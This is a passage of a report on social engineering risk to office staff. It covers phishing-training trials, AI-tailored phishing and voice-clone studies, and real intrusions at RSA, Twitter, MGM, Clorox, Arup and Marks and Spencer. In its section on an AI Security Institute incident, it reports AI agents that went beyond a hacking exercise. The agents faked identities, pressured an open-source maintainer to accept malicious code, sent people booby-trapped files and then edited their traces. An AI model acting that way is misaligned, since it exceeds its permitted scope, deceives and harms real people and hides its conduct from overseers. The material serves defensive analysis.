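People who did read the page may not have needed it. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson on the page from the effect of the reminder that comes with failing a test. A company sent three phishing emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees in nine randomly assigned groups. After a failure, some employees saw the usual teaching page. Others received only an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received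 no follow-up.

The teaching page and the warning both helped people who had already failed a test. In the control group, 7.9% (ten people) fell for all three emails, against 0.7% (one person) of those who saw the page and 1.5% (two people) of those who received the warning. The warning taught nothing about phishing but worked about as well as the page, though these numbers are small. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice brought no measurable benefit, and promising a box of chocolates did not increase reporting.

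Interviews with 25 of the participants support this. Twenty had failed at least two of the three tests, yet they generally knew what phishing was and how to recognise it. They blamed the amount of email and time pressure, and one said that clicking on links was simply how they worked. Lain and colleagues conclude that the tests help by reminding people to be careful, and that the lesson adds little. This could also explain why training failed in the 2021 experiment, where the messages came much further apart and people had more time to forget a reminder.

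*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined why the same people keep clicking, using records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. The gap may reflect lasting differences between people, such as a hurried job or a trusting nature. Clicking could also have made people more likely to click again, if landing on a friendly page taught them that it was harmless.

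A company would respond differently to each of these explanations, but they are hard to separate because the university showed the page only to people who had clicked. Hydari and colleagues weighted the data to account for each person's earlier clicks and reports, and used each person's first result and other background information to stand in for lasting traits. Without either correction, a click and the page that followed appeared to raise the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. Correcting only for lasting traits cut this to 1.4 points, while making both corrections gave 7.1. They treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the lower and upper bounds of the true effect.

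They also conclude that most repeat clicking reflects people's lasting traits. The lower bound supports this, but at the upper bound lasting traits and earlier behaviour account for only about 40% of the uncorrected 11.6 points. It is still uncertain how much repeat clicking comes from lasting traits and how much from experience.

Everyone who clicked at this university saw a teaching page, so the study compares people who clicked with people who didn't, and its result does not mean that the pages do harm. The San Diego trial is a better test of the page itself because it compares people who clicked and saw a page with people who clicked and saw an error message. In that trial, the page helped slightly.

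The best argument for training is that most companies do it badly and could do it better. Hydari and colleagues compared the training pages that people saw after clicking a simulated phishing email. A click raised the chance of clicking again by 6.2 percentage points when the page had none of the features they coded, but by only 0.1 points when it appealed to emotion and explained how to report a suspicious message. The university did not assign these designs at random, so other differences between the campaigns may have contributed.

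The San Diego data suggest that interactive training may also help. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received one and did not finish it. However, careful people may be more likely to finish, and would have clicked less anyway. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished the written version showed no such improvement. But finishing the written version took one click, while the interactive version required an answer to every question, so the people who finished it were probably more careful. Even if the whole 19% were due to the training and every employee finished it, a lure that now fools 31% of staff would still fool about 26%.

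Experts also disagree about penalties. Dameff and Mirian want companies to stop punishing people who fail, while the security team at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied wanted stiffer penalties for repeat clickers. In the 2024 ETH study, a mild threat reduced failures, which gives the security team some support. But employees who expect to be punished for clicking also have a reason not to report it, and the company then loses a report that could have limited the damage.

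### Reporting

When an employee reports a phishing message, the security team can delete it from other inboxes, block the fake site and reset the logins of people who fell for it. A quick report can therefore protect everyone who has not yet opened the message.

Employees can report phishing quickly and keep doing so for a long time. In the 2021 ETH experiment, the company added a reporting button to its email program. About 10% of the reports on a simulated message arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months. The researchers estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. An automatic filter handled most of the reports, which left the IT department with about 1.5 emails a day to check. In the last five months, the reports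 would also have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns.

The experiments are mixed on whether employees' reports come soon enough. F-Secure found that in the first five minutes after delivery, more than three people clicked for every one who reported. Reports caught up later, and Connor expects them to outnumber clicks after half an hour. Rozema and Davis compared the timing for each message and training group, and found that a report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of cases. In the rest, the attacker would have had a victim before the company had a warning. A later report can still help if the intruder needs hours to get from the first account to a more useful one.

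Making reporting easy seems to increase it more than training does. In the organisation where all staff had a reporting button, 47% reported F-Secure's email, against 13% in one where staff had to forward it. These organisations may differ in other ways, but a third organisation had given the button to only two groups of staff, and there 44% of those with it reported the email, against 11% of those without. Training made no significant difference to reporting in Rozema and Davis' study, and Hydari and colleagues found that clicking and being shown a teaching page raised reporting by less than one percentage point. Ho and colleagues, who ran the largest trial of training, did not study reporting.

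Reporting also varies by job. Office workers in the 2021 experiment reported 22% of the simulated messages they received, rarely connected team leaders 10%, and shop workers 8%. If support agents at an AI developer resemble the shop workers, the company should expect fewer warnings from them than from its office staff, and an easy way to report would matter most for the agents.

### What the experiments can show about an AI developer

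None of these studies names an AI developer as its subject. The employers include a logistics company, a hospital system, two universities and a financial firm, and Lain and colleagues doubted in 2021 that their results would apply to software companies with very specialised staff. Some findings are still likely to hold at AI developers because they recurred in different kinds of workplace. Every workforce had employees who were deceived, a convincing lure mattered far more than training, and technical staff were not notably careful.

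The click rates are also high enough to matter for the threat models. In the earlier example of 500 employees, each person's chance of being fooled had to be about 0.14% for the chance of a foothold to fall to 50%. The weakest lure at UC San Diego Health drew clicks at thirteen times that rate. No experiment has come close to achieving what a company would need if it relied on training to keep every intruder out of every office account.

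The experiments exaggerate the danger in two ways. First, companies let the test messages through their email filters in order to measure human behaviour. When UC San Diego Health set this up incorrectly for two groups of staff, Microsoft's filter caught nearly all of the messages. A real attacker would have to write a message that the filter does not recognise. Second, a click is only the start of an intrusion, since a password typed into a fake page is of little use where the company requires a security key.

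In other respects the experiments probably understate the danger. The ETH researchers used broad messages that could be sent to a whole company, and deliberately avoided ones tailored to individuals. The logistics company dropped a planned test, a fake request from its chief executive, because it caused too much confusion. At the university, a committee with members from HR and the legal office approved every message in advance. An intelligence service would face no such limits. It could spend weeks posing as a promising candidate, exchange several harmless messages with a recruiter and send the malicious file only when the recruiter was expecting one. A test that sends a single unexpected message with a generic link does not reproduce this kind of attack.

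A developer could make its phishing tests more realistic by sending employees the kinds of requests they normally handle, such as a candidate's portfolio for a recruiter or a change of bank details for the accounts team. It would have to count passwords entered and files opened instead of clicks, and repeat the test over many months because the teams are small. The results would still reveal more about how the company handles strangers' files than about which employees are gullible, because opening such files is part of the job.

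The finding on reporting is the least likely to carry over to a targeted attack, because a report becomes more likely as more people receive the message. If each office worker reports 22% of phishing messages, independently of colleagues, a campaign that reaches ten of them has a 92% chance of producing at least one report, but a message to a single recruiter has only a 22% chance. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has good reason to write to very few people and choose them carefully.

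## Experiments with AI-written messages, cloned voices and AI agents

An attacker who writes to a particular recruiter has to find out who the recruiter is and invent a plausible reason for writing. Language models can now do both, which could increase the risk to staff who deal with strangers. Messages could become more convincing, which raises the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds. Tailoring could become cheaper, so that attackers can afford it for an accounts clerk as well as for a chief executive. Attackers could also send more messages, which raises the number of attempts *n*. Researchers have measured how convincing AI-written emails are and what they cost to produce, but experiments cannot show how many of these emails attackers send.

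### Tailored emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient, as well as people. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email, chosen at random. A generic scam email drew clicks from 12% of recipients, and emails written by human experts drew clicks from 54%. Emails from an AI tool that researched each person online and wrote the message by itself also drew clicks from 54%, or 56% when a person checked the tool's work first. The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets.

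Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The human experts sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, and it worked as well as the emails the AI wrote for each recipient. Much of the gap between 12% and 54% may therefore come from a well-chosen story. The tool's savings are clearer, since the researchers needed about 34 minutes per person to do its work by hand for four targets, while the tool cost about four cents per email.

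In a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff of a German technical university as part of its regular phishing training. For the tailored emails, AI models were given only a person's email address. They searched the web for it, summarised what they found, chose a fake sender and wrote the message. For comparison, an experienced researcher tailored 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

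| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for the AI-tailored emails because they divide by the number sent. The generic emails did about equally well whoever wrote them, much as GPT-4 had matched a communications professional in the earlier university study of messages from colleagues. AI's advantage in this experiment therefore came from tailoring rather than better writing.

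Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by AI almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. They could tailor emails only for people with some public information online, but most recipients of the generic emails had none. Among the 600 people who had public information but received a generic email, about 5.9% clicked, compared with about 3.6% of generic-email recipients without any. Measured against those 600, people who received AI-tailored emails clicked about 1.8 times as often.

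The effect of tailoring almost disappeared for people with a lot of information online. They clicked on 6.3% of tailored emails and 5% to 6% of generic ones, while people with little or moderate information clicked on about 12% of tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the concrete details. Recruiters and salespeople often have long public profiles because their work depends on being found, but in this test people with long profiles were not more likely to click.

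Better models might well change that. The experiment used small open models that ran on a single graphics card, and a person working from the same information did more than twice as well. The university had also warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming. On the other hand, the researchers arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter, but that probably mattered little, because the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

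AI may do better than such filters. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 15%. That rate would be a serious nuisance for a recruiter whose genuine mail comes mostly from strangers.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined which details make a message convincing. GPT-4o wrote emails for 180 working Americans, each using one of four levels of detail. The lowest level named only the workplace, and the highest also included the person's job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. With each level, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled from the lowest to the highest. Everyone knew the emails were fake, so the study measured what people thought they would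 do. Wrong or vague details made people more suspicious.

An intruder who can read one office employee's email can learn about shared projects that an outsider would rarely know about, which makes it easier to deceive the next person. For a first approach, knowing the employer may be enough. The student thesis *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions* analyses a simulated campaign at a professional services firm, in which emails tailored to the firm led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual.

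### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software can generate new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of a few minutes or less. Anyone at an AI developer who has appeared on a podcast has made enough of their voice public to be cloned. An employee who takes a call from a supposed colleague may ask whether the voice is that colleague's, and whether it is human.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these questions separately, using clones of 220 speakers. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, listeners took them for the same person about 80% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the typical listener made that mistake 11% of the time. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were AI.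 They recognised 61% of the clones and mistook 33% of the real voices for AI.

Recognising a caller's voice gives almost no protection against a clone, though it used to be a reasonable check because an impostor who merely sounded similar would usually fail it. If one in every 100 callers claiming to be a certain executive is a clone, and a payroll clerk always recognises the real executive but also accepts 80% of the clones, then recognising the voice lowers the chance that the caller is a clone only from 1% to 0.8%. A clerk who remembers a colleague's voice may do better or worse than a stranger comparing two clips.

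People can't reliably identify AI-generated speech by listening. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with fakes from 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71% of the fakes overall but only 61% of those from commercial services. They also recognised just 64% of the real voices, down from 73% in a similar game in 2021, so people have become more suspicious without becoming better at spotting fakes. Players who rated themselves as IT experts scored only about four percentage points higher than everyone else, which gives little reason to expect engineers to do much better than non-technical staff.

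At those rates, a help desk that relied on its agents to detect cloned voices by ear would be unworkable. If one caller in 1,000 used a commercial clone, agents would suspect about 360 of the other 999 and miss the fraud about four times in ten. In practice they would probably suspect far fewer people, because they aren't playing a game about fakes, and so would miss more of the fraud. Müller, who also works for the voice company Resemble AI, and Choong report that detection software was right 94.5% of the time on the same clips, but such software often does worse on unfamiliar speech systems.

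Forensic voice examiners also struggle to detect cloned voices. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested two of the three examiners who regularly compare speakers for Czech criminal cases. In English, the examiners recognised 94% of the sentences from a 2022 cloning system but only 65% of those from a commercial service's 2024 version. In Czech, the language of their casework, one examiner missed 12 of 16 commercially cloned sentences. The other caught all 16 but also labelled 11 of 16 genuine sentences as fake. Even with the tools of a normal investigation, the first examiner did not flag two of the four Czech recordings that were entirely commercial clones. The software used in these investigations compares voices to establish who is speaking, so a good clone can pass as the real speaker.

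All these listeners were judging strangers or public figures, but a payroll clerk may know the executive well. Evidence on whether familiarity helps is thin and contradictory. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 28 Spanish listeners judged real and cloned interviews with Spanish celebrities. They were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, which is not a significant difference. An earlier survey of 200 people, cited in the paper, found accuracy of about 80% for known voices and 50% for unknown ones. In preliminary results reported in CREST's *Synthetic Celebs, Fabricated Family*, 120 listeners were worse at recognising fakes of Donald Trump than of a less famous celebrity. Knowing a celebrity's voice is also different from knowing the voice of a colleague the clerk speaks to every week.

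Voice cloning probably helps attackers less against help desks than against payroll clerks. In a company with thousands of employees, help desk agents do not know most callers' voices, so an attacker only has to sound like a plausible employee, which human impostors could always do. A payroll clerk, however, may make no check beyond recognising the boss. Fraudsters exploited that kind of trust at the engineering firm Arup, where a finance worker paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Neither help desk agents nor payroll clerks can safely treat a voice as proof of identity, so both need another check, such as calling back on the number in the staff directory.

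AI can also conduct the call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes ViKing, a system that Figueiredo and colleagues built by connecting a language model to speech software and a phone line. In controlled experiments, its calls extracted sensitive information from people at what Bhatti and colleagues call "substantial rates". In their own experiment, Bhatti and colleagues played 22 listeners recordings of 16 scam-call openings, half in stock AI voices and half read by people. The listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The sample is tiny, but stock voices are a fair test for a help desk, where staff don't know the caller's voice.

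Spotting the scam may not be enough either. Bhatti and colleagues also cite research by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls even after expressing suspicion. Help desk agents therefore need a rule that lets them stop a call when they feel uneasy, as well as the ability to spot a scam.

### The AI Security Institute incident

Researchers in the email and phone experiments instructed the AI to deceive people, but in July 2026 an AI agent did so without being asked, during a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The exercise was run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its *Incident Report*, published in early August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took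 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

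The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said its model had gone outside the test environment and done things the exercise did not require, CNN's Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. They report social engineering by both companies' models, but the fake identities AISI describes came from Mythos 5.

The test conditions explain part of this behaviour. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, which led the agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But agents also went beyond it in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering. It is still unsure when they understood that they were dealing with real people.

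The incident is good evidence that an agent can, without a human plan, choose its targets, invent people to vouch for its work, keep going for some time and try to cover its tracks. An attacker could ask for this behaviour, although the public versions of these models have filters that AISI had turned off.

It is much weaker evidence about attacks on office staff. Most of the behaviour came from one sustained effort by one agent, and that effort failed, so it gives no success rate. The agent approached and pressured a software maintainer because they could approve the code, and the maintainer's job included checking code from strangers before accepting it. A recruiter usually has no such step, because reading a stranger's CV means opening the file. It is unknown whether an agent would have done better against a recruiter.

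AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cautions that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is. In other experiments, AISI has found that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. But changing someone's mind about a political question in an experiment is different from getting an employee to give away a login, and employees have procedures to follow.

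### Attacks at scale

With AI, an attacker could send a tailored email to every employee instead of choosing between the finance department and the engineers. The researcher in Czybik and colleagues' study needed seven minutes per email. At that rate, writing to all 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September 2026 would take about 620 hours. The study's AI system cost under three cents per email, or about $160 for all of them.

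This could weaken the argument that exposure makes non-technical staff the weakest link. In the earlier invented example, the recruiter was more likely than the engineer to be fooled during a year only because the recruiter received five times as many attempts. If easy tailoring meant that the engineer also received fifty attempts, the engineer's chance of being fooled would rise from 40% to 92%, above the recruiter's 64%. The recruiter would still have to open strangers' files, but would no longer face more attempts than everyone else.

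Finding out whether attackers have started to work this way requires data on real attacks. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of breaches. If spear phishing is rare because it takes too much work, AI should now be increasing its share. To attribute an increase to AI, researchers would need comparable counts from before and after cheap models became available, and a way to tell which emails AI had written.

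A large campaign also leaves patterns that defenders can use to block it. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the university could have used the fake senders' names to block the emails once it had noticed them. Criminals who need only one victim out of thousands may accept that risk, but an attacker who has to stay hidden would gain more from using AI to prepare a few approaches well.

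## Intrusions at other companies: cases and incident counts

Experiments measure who is fooled, but records of real intrusions also show what attackers did next. The best-documented cases come from companies that had to explain the intrusion to investors, a court, a parliament or a regulator. The cases below show how an intrusion can proceed from each office role, but they are too few to show how often attackers get in through each one. The annual incident counts are the best evidence for that.

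### Recruiting and HR

RSA, an American security company, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that generate login codes, to banks, governments and defence contractors. In March 2011 it disclosed that intruders had stolen information about the product. Uri Rivner, an RSA executive, described the attack on the company's blog that April. Over two days, the attackers had sent emails with the subject line "2011 Recruitment Plan" to two small groups of employees whom Rivner did not consider especially valuable targets. One employee retrieved the message from the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which exploited a flaw in Flash that Adobe had not yet fixed and gave the attackers control of the computer.

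From there they collected other people's logins, worked up to administrators' accounts and reached servers that held SecurID data. RSA noticed the intrusion while it was under way, but the attackers had already taken files. In 2021, after ten-year confidentiality agreements expired, former RSA staff told Wired magazine that the stolen files included the "seeds", the secret numbers from which each token computes its codes. In June 2011 RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and offered to replace customers' tokens.

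Like model weights, the seeds were a compact set of secret data on which a whole product depended. The employee who opened the spreadsheet did not need access to them. No patch existed that could have stopped the first step, but keeping the seeds on systems that nobody could reach from the office network probably would have stopped the theft.

RSA did not say which departments the recipients worked in, so the case doesn't show that recruiters are easy to deceive. The attackers needed only a subject that sounded like HR business. Similarly, the most successful lures in the phishing experiments were fake notices about leave or the dress code.

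The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) from Unit 42, the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case closer to a recruiter's daily work. An Iranian group that Unit 42 calls Screening Serpens approached an employee through LinkedIn and personal email and sent a tailored CV that installed malware. The group then gathered credentials, surveyed the company's systems, installed a back door and tried to remove its traces. Because part of the approach went through a personal mailbox, the company's email filter had little chance of catching it. Opening the file in an isolated viewer, separate from the employee's computer, might have contained the malware.

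Attackers also pose as recruiters. Unit 42 describes a North Korean-style operation in which attackers invented a company, with AI-generated staff profiles on several social networks, to make their approaches to candidates look genuine. Campaigns of this type usually target software developers, who open a stranger's files because they want the job, so engineers share some of the exposure that recruiters have.

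### Staff with internal tools

In July 2020, attackers took control of 130 Twitter accounts, including those of public figures and cryptocurrency firms, and advertised a fake bitcoin offer. They stole more than $118,000, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck's summary of an investigation by the New York State Department of Financial Services.

The attackers phoned Twitter employees, said they were from the IT department and offered help with the VPN, the software that connects remote staff to the company's network. The story was believable because everyone was working through the VPN at the time and it often failed, according to SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials*. The callers sent employees to a copy of the login page. When an employee typed in a password, the attackers entered it on the real site, which sent a prompt to the employee's phone, and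 some employees approved it. Four employees fell for the calls, according to Cooley's account for New York University's programme on corporate compliance.

The first employee the attackers deceived could not use the tools that controlled customers' accounts. The attackers used that employee's login to read internal pages and learn who could, then called those people. With the tools, the attackers could change the email address on an account and reset its password.

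The regulator blamed Twitter more than its employees. It found weak access controls, identity management and monitoring. Twitter had been without a chief information security officer since December 2019 and had added no significant protections when its staff began working from home in March 2020. Phishing-resistant sign-in would have stopped this attack. In 2022, Cloudflare's security keys stopped a similar attack that succeeded at Twilio.

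Four employees gave in to the callers, but several others reported the calls, which helped to end the attack. According to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*, these reports were the company's first warning.

A campaign in the first half of 2025 took less effort because the employees who were phoned already had access to the data the callers wanted. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident response company, describes how a group it calls UNC6040 persuaded employees to hand over credentials and approve an application that looked like a legitimate business tool. The group controlled the application and used it to copy the company's data. Some victims later received extortion demands under the name ShinyHunters. A rule that only administrators may approve new applications would have blocked the employees' approvals. At an AI developer,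 sales and support staff are the most likely to have this kind of access, which leads to customer records rather than model weights.

### Finance

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing at first, but was convinced by a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police later said that the fraudsters had created all of these figures from public footage, and that the figures gave instructions without really conversing. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth about HK$200 million ($25 million) in total, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim.

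The fraudsters needed only the employee's authority to make payments, so they did not need lateral movement. Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. A call to the chief financial officer on a number from the staff directory would probably have stopped the first transfer, as would approval by a second person who had not been on the video call and who checked the request independently.

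The employee was suspicious at first, which is the reaction training usually aims to produce, but the fraudsters overcame that suspicion with more convincing evidence. A compulsory check applies however convincing the evidence looks.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools data from almost a hundred organisations, found that requests to change payment details make up about 3% of the attacks that email filters block, while ordinary phishing makes up 80%. The 3% figure understates the risk to accounts clerks, since a clerk with payment authority can lose a great deal of money to one message.

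### Help desks

The hotel and casino company MGM Resorts shut down many of its systems in September 2023 after an intrusion. Slot machines, room keys and booking systems failed, and MGM estimated that the intrusion reduced its quarterly earnings by about $100 million. According to the criminals and people in contact with them, the intruders found an employee on LinkedIn, impersonated that person in a call to the help desk, and got into the employee's account. The ransomware gang ALPHV claimed that it then obtained the highest administrator rights in MGM's Okta system, which handles single sign-on, and in its Microsoft cloud, and later encrypted more than 100 servers.

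Independent evidence makes the route plausible. Two weeks before the MGM attack became public, Okta warned that callers were persuading its customers' help desks to remove all second login factors from highly privileged accounts. In the month the MGM attack became public, Caesars Entertainment, another casino company, told investors that intruders had deceived an outside IT support supplier.

The Clorox case is better documented, though only from Clorox's side. In July 2025, the cleaning products company sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for about $380 million. According to the complaint, a caller phoned the desk several times on 11 August 2023 and got it to issue new passwords and reset the second login factor without proof of identity. The intruder used one employee's account to learn enough to impersonate another, who worked in IT security, and the desk reset that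 person's login too. The attack disrupted production and left Clorox processing orders by hand.

Clorox says that it gave the help desk a written procedure for verifying callers and that the agents ignored it. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help desk work, not to manage security, and called Clorox's own defences inept. Both accounts could be true, since the agents may have skipped the check and Clorox's defences may have let one reset do too much damage.

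Intruders broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer on 17 April 2025. The chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that they had impersonated someone using that person's details, and had got in partly through a third party. According to press reports, the impersonators persuaded help desk staff to reset a login and stole the file in which Windows keeps a company's password data. Marks and Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. Checking callers by what they know fails against an impostor who has researched the answers, so help desks need a check that the impostor cannot prepare for, such as calling the employee back on a number already on file or asking the employee's manager.

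Attackers have also posed as IT staff. In January 2026, Google's threat researchers described a campaign in which attackers phoned employees and said that the company was updating its login settings. They sent the employees to a fake sign-in page, captured the password and code, and registered their own device as a second factor. Single sign-on then let them open the company's cloud applications and copy documents and messages. In at least one case they also deleted the email that told the employee about the new device. Phishing-resistant sign-in would have defeated the fake page, and a second check before activating a new device would have caught the registration.

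Unit 42 (2025) also describes three cases at unnamed companies in which a caller deceived the help desk. In one, the intruder passed the identity check with leaked and public information, got the help desk to reset the second factor and copied more than 350 gigabytes of data, using no malware. In another, the caller phoned several times over several days, learned how the desk worked and adapted the story until an agent agreed to a reset. Within minutes, the company noticed a login from an unexpected place and shut the intruder out. In the third, the caller posed as a travelling executive. The agent reset the login, but the company's rules flagged an unfamiliar device and location, and the intruder got no data.

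The help desk failed in all three cases, but only one company lost data. The outcome depended on what happened after the reset. A developer that treats a newly reset login as suspect for some hours can tolerate an occasional mistake by a help desk agent.

### The cases compared

The table lists the seven main cases. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Case | First person deceived | Did that person have the access the intruder wanted? | How the intruder got further | What the intruder reached | Control most likely to have stopped it |
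|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Employee who opened a spreadsheet | No | Collected other people's logins, including administrators' | Secret data behind SecurID | Keeping the data off any system the office could reach |
| Twitter, 2020 | Employee called by "IT" | No | Read internal pages, then called staff who had the tools | 130 customer accounts | Phishing-resistant sign-in |
| MGM, 2023 | Help desk agent, by the criminals' account | No | Administrator rights in single sign-on and cloud systems | Over 100 servers | Strict identity checks for resets |
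| Clorox, 2023 | Outsourced help desk agent | No | A second reset, for an IT security employee | Systems that ran production and orders | Following the procedure for verifying callers |
| Arup, 2024 | Finance employee | Yes | Not needed | About $25 million | Calling back on a known number |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Help desk staff, according to press reports | No | Stolen Windows password data, according to the same reports | Online sales systems and customer data | A check that public details cannot satisfy |
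| Single sign-on campaign, January 2026 | Employees called by "IT" | Often | Registered a new device and used single sign-on | Documents and messages in cloud applications | Phishing-resistant sign-in |

In five of the seven cases, the first person deceived did not have access to what the intruder wanted. The exceptions were Arup, where the employee could make the payments, and the 2026 campaign, where an ordinary employee's login often gave enough access to be worth stealing. At MGM, Clorox and, if the press reports are right, Marks and Spencer, the intruders got the missing access through identity systems, meaning the software and staff that issue, check and reset logins. In the 2026 campaign, these systems let intruders use one stolen login for many applications. The RSA intruders collected other people's logins by spying on computers, and the Twitter intruders did so by making more calls.

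The help desk agent at Clorox, who could not run a factory or read its plans, could give a caller the account of someone with far more access. The support agents bribed at Coinbase could already see the customer records that criminals paid them for.

Technical staff are sometimes the first victims too, and the intruder then needs fewer steps to reach sensitive systems. At a medical technology company that Unit 42 assisted, an administrator searching for a tool downloaded a malicious version from a fake site. A colleague with control over the whole Windows network then received the link in an internal call. The attackers deployed ransomware and disrupted manufacturing and shipping for an extended period. In another case, attackers persuaded a developer on an open-source forum to try a poisoned debugging tool, took the cloud credentials stored on the developer's machine and made unauthorised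 withdrawals on several blockchain networks.

An employee's report helps less when the intruder moves quickly. In one of Unit 42's cases, the intruder went from first access to control of the Windows network in under 40 minutes. Across its 2025 cases, the fastest quarter of intrusions had copied data out within 72 minutes, but the median was two days. In the ETH Zurich phishing experiment, between 30% and 40% of reports arrived within half an hour, which is early enough to act before data is copied out in the median intrusion, but only just early enough in the fastest ones. Some criminals also pass access to a second group. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, gives a median of 22 seconds between the first break-in and this handover in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The second group's tools are often already in place when it takes over.

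### How many intrusions begin with deception

Several security companies publish yearly counts of how intruders first got in. The four below count different things, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Count | What it covers | Phishing by message | Live deception, mostly by phone | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 | About 20,000 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025, excluding staff errors and misuse | 16% | 6% | 31% |
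| Mandiant, 2026 | Its own 2025 investigations in which it could identify the way in | 6% (email only) | 11% | 32% |
| Unit 42, 2026 | More than 750 of its own cases in 2025 | 22% | No separate figure | 22% |
| Unit 42, 2025 | Its own cases, May 2024 to May 2025 | 23% | About 8% | No figure for this period |

The two forms of deception add up to 22% for Verizon, if no breach is counted twice, and 17% for Mandiant. Unit 42's 2025 report put social engineering at 36% of its cases, and Expert Insights' *90% of Breaches Linked to Preventable Gaps, Unit 42 Finds* gives 33% for the 2026 report. Attackers thus get in through deception in about a sixth to a third of the intrusions these companies see, and through software flaws in about a fifth to a third. Verizon and Mandiant both rank software flaws first.

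Much of the gap between Mandiant's and Unit 42's figures comes from how they define social engineering. Unit 42 includes fake software downloads and fake error messages. Mandiant puts poisoned search results and malicious advertisements under "web compromise", which accounts for 8% of its cases. Adding that category brings Mandiant's figure to 25%.

Mandiant's count may also miss deceptions that led to intrusions it records under other categories. It records an intrusion as "stolen credentials" (9%) when the first sign is a login with a valid password, and as "prior compromise" (10%) when another group had already broken in. Some of those passwords and earlier break-ins must have come from phishing. If all of them had, deception would account for 36% of Mandiant's cases, or 44% with web compromise included. These figures are upper limits, because software flaws and malware that steals saved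 passwords also lead to intrusions in both categories.

### Phone and email

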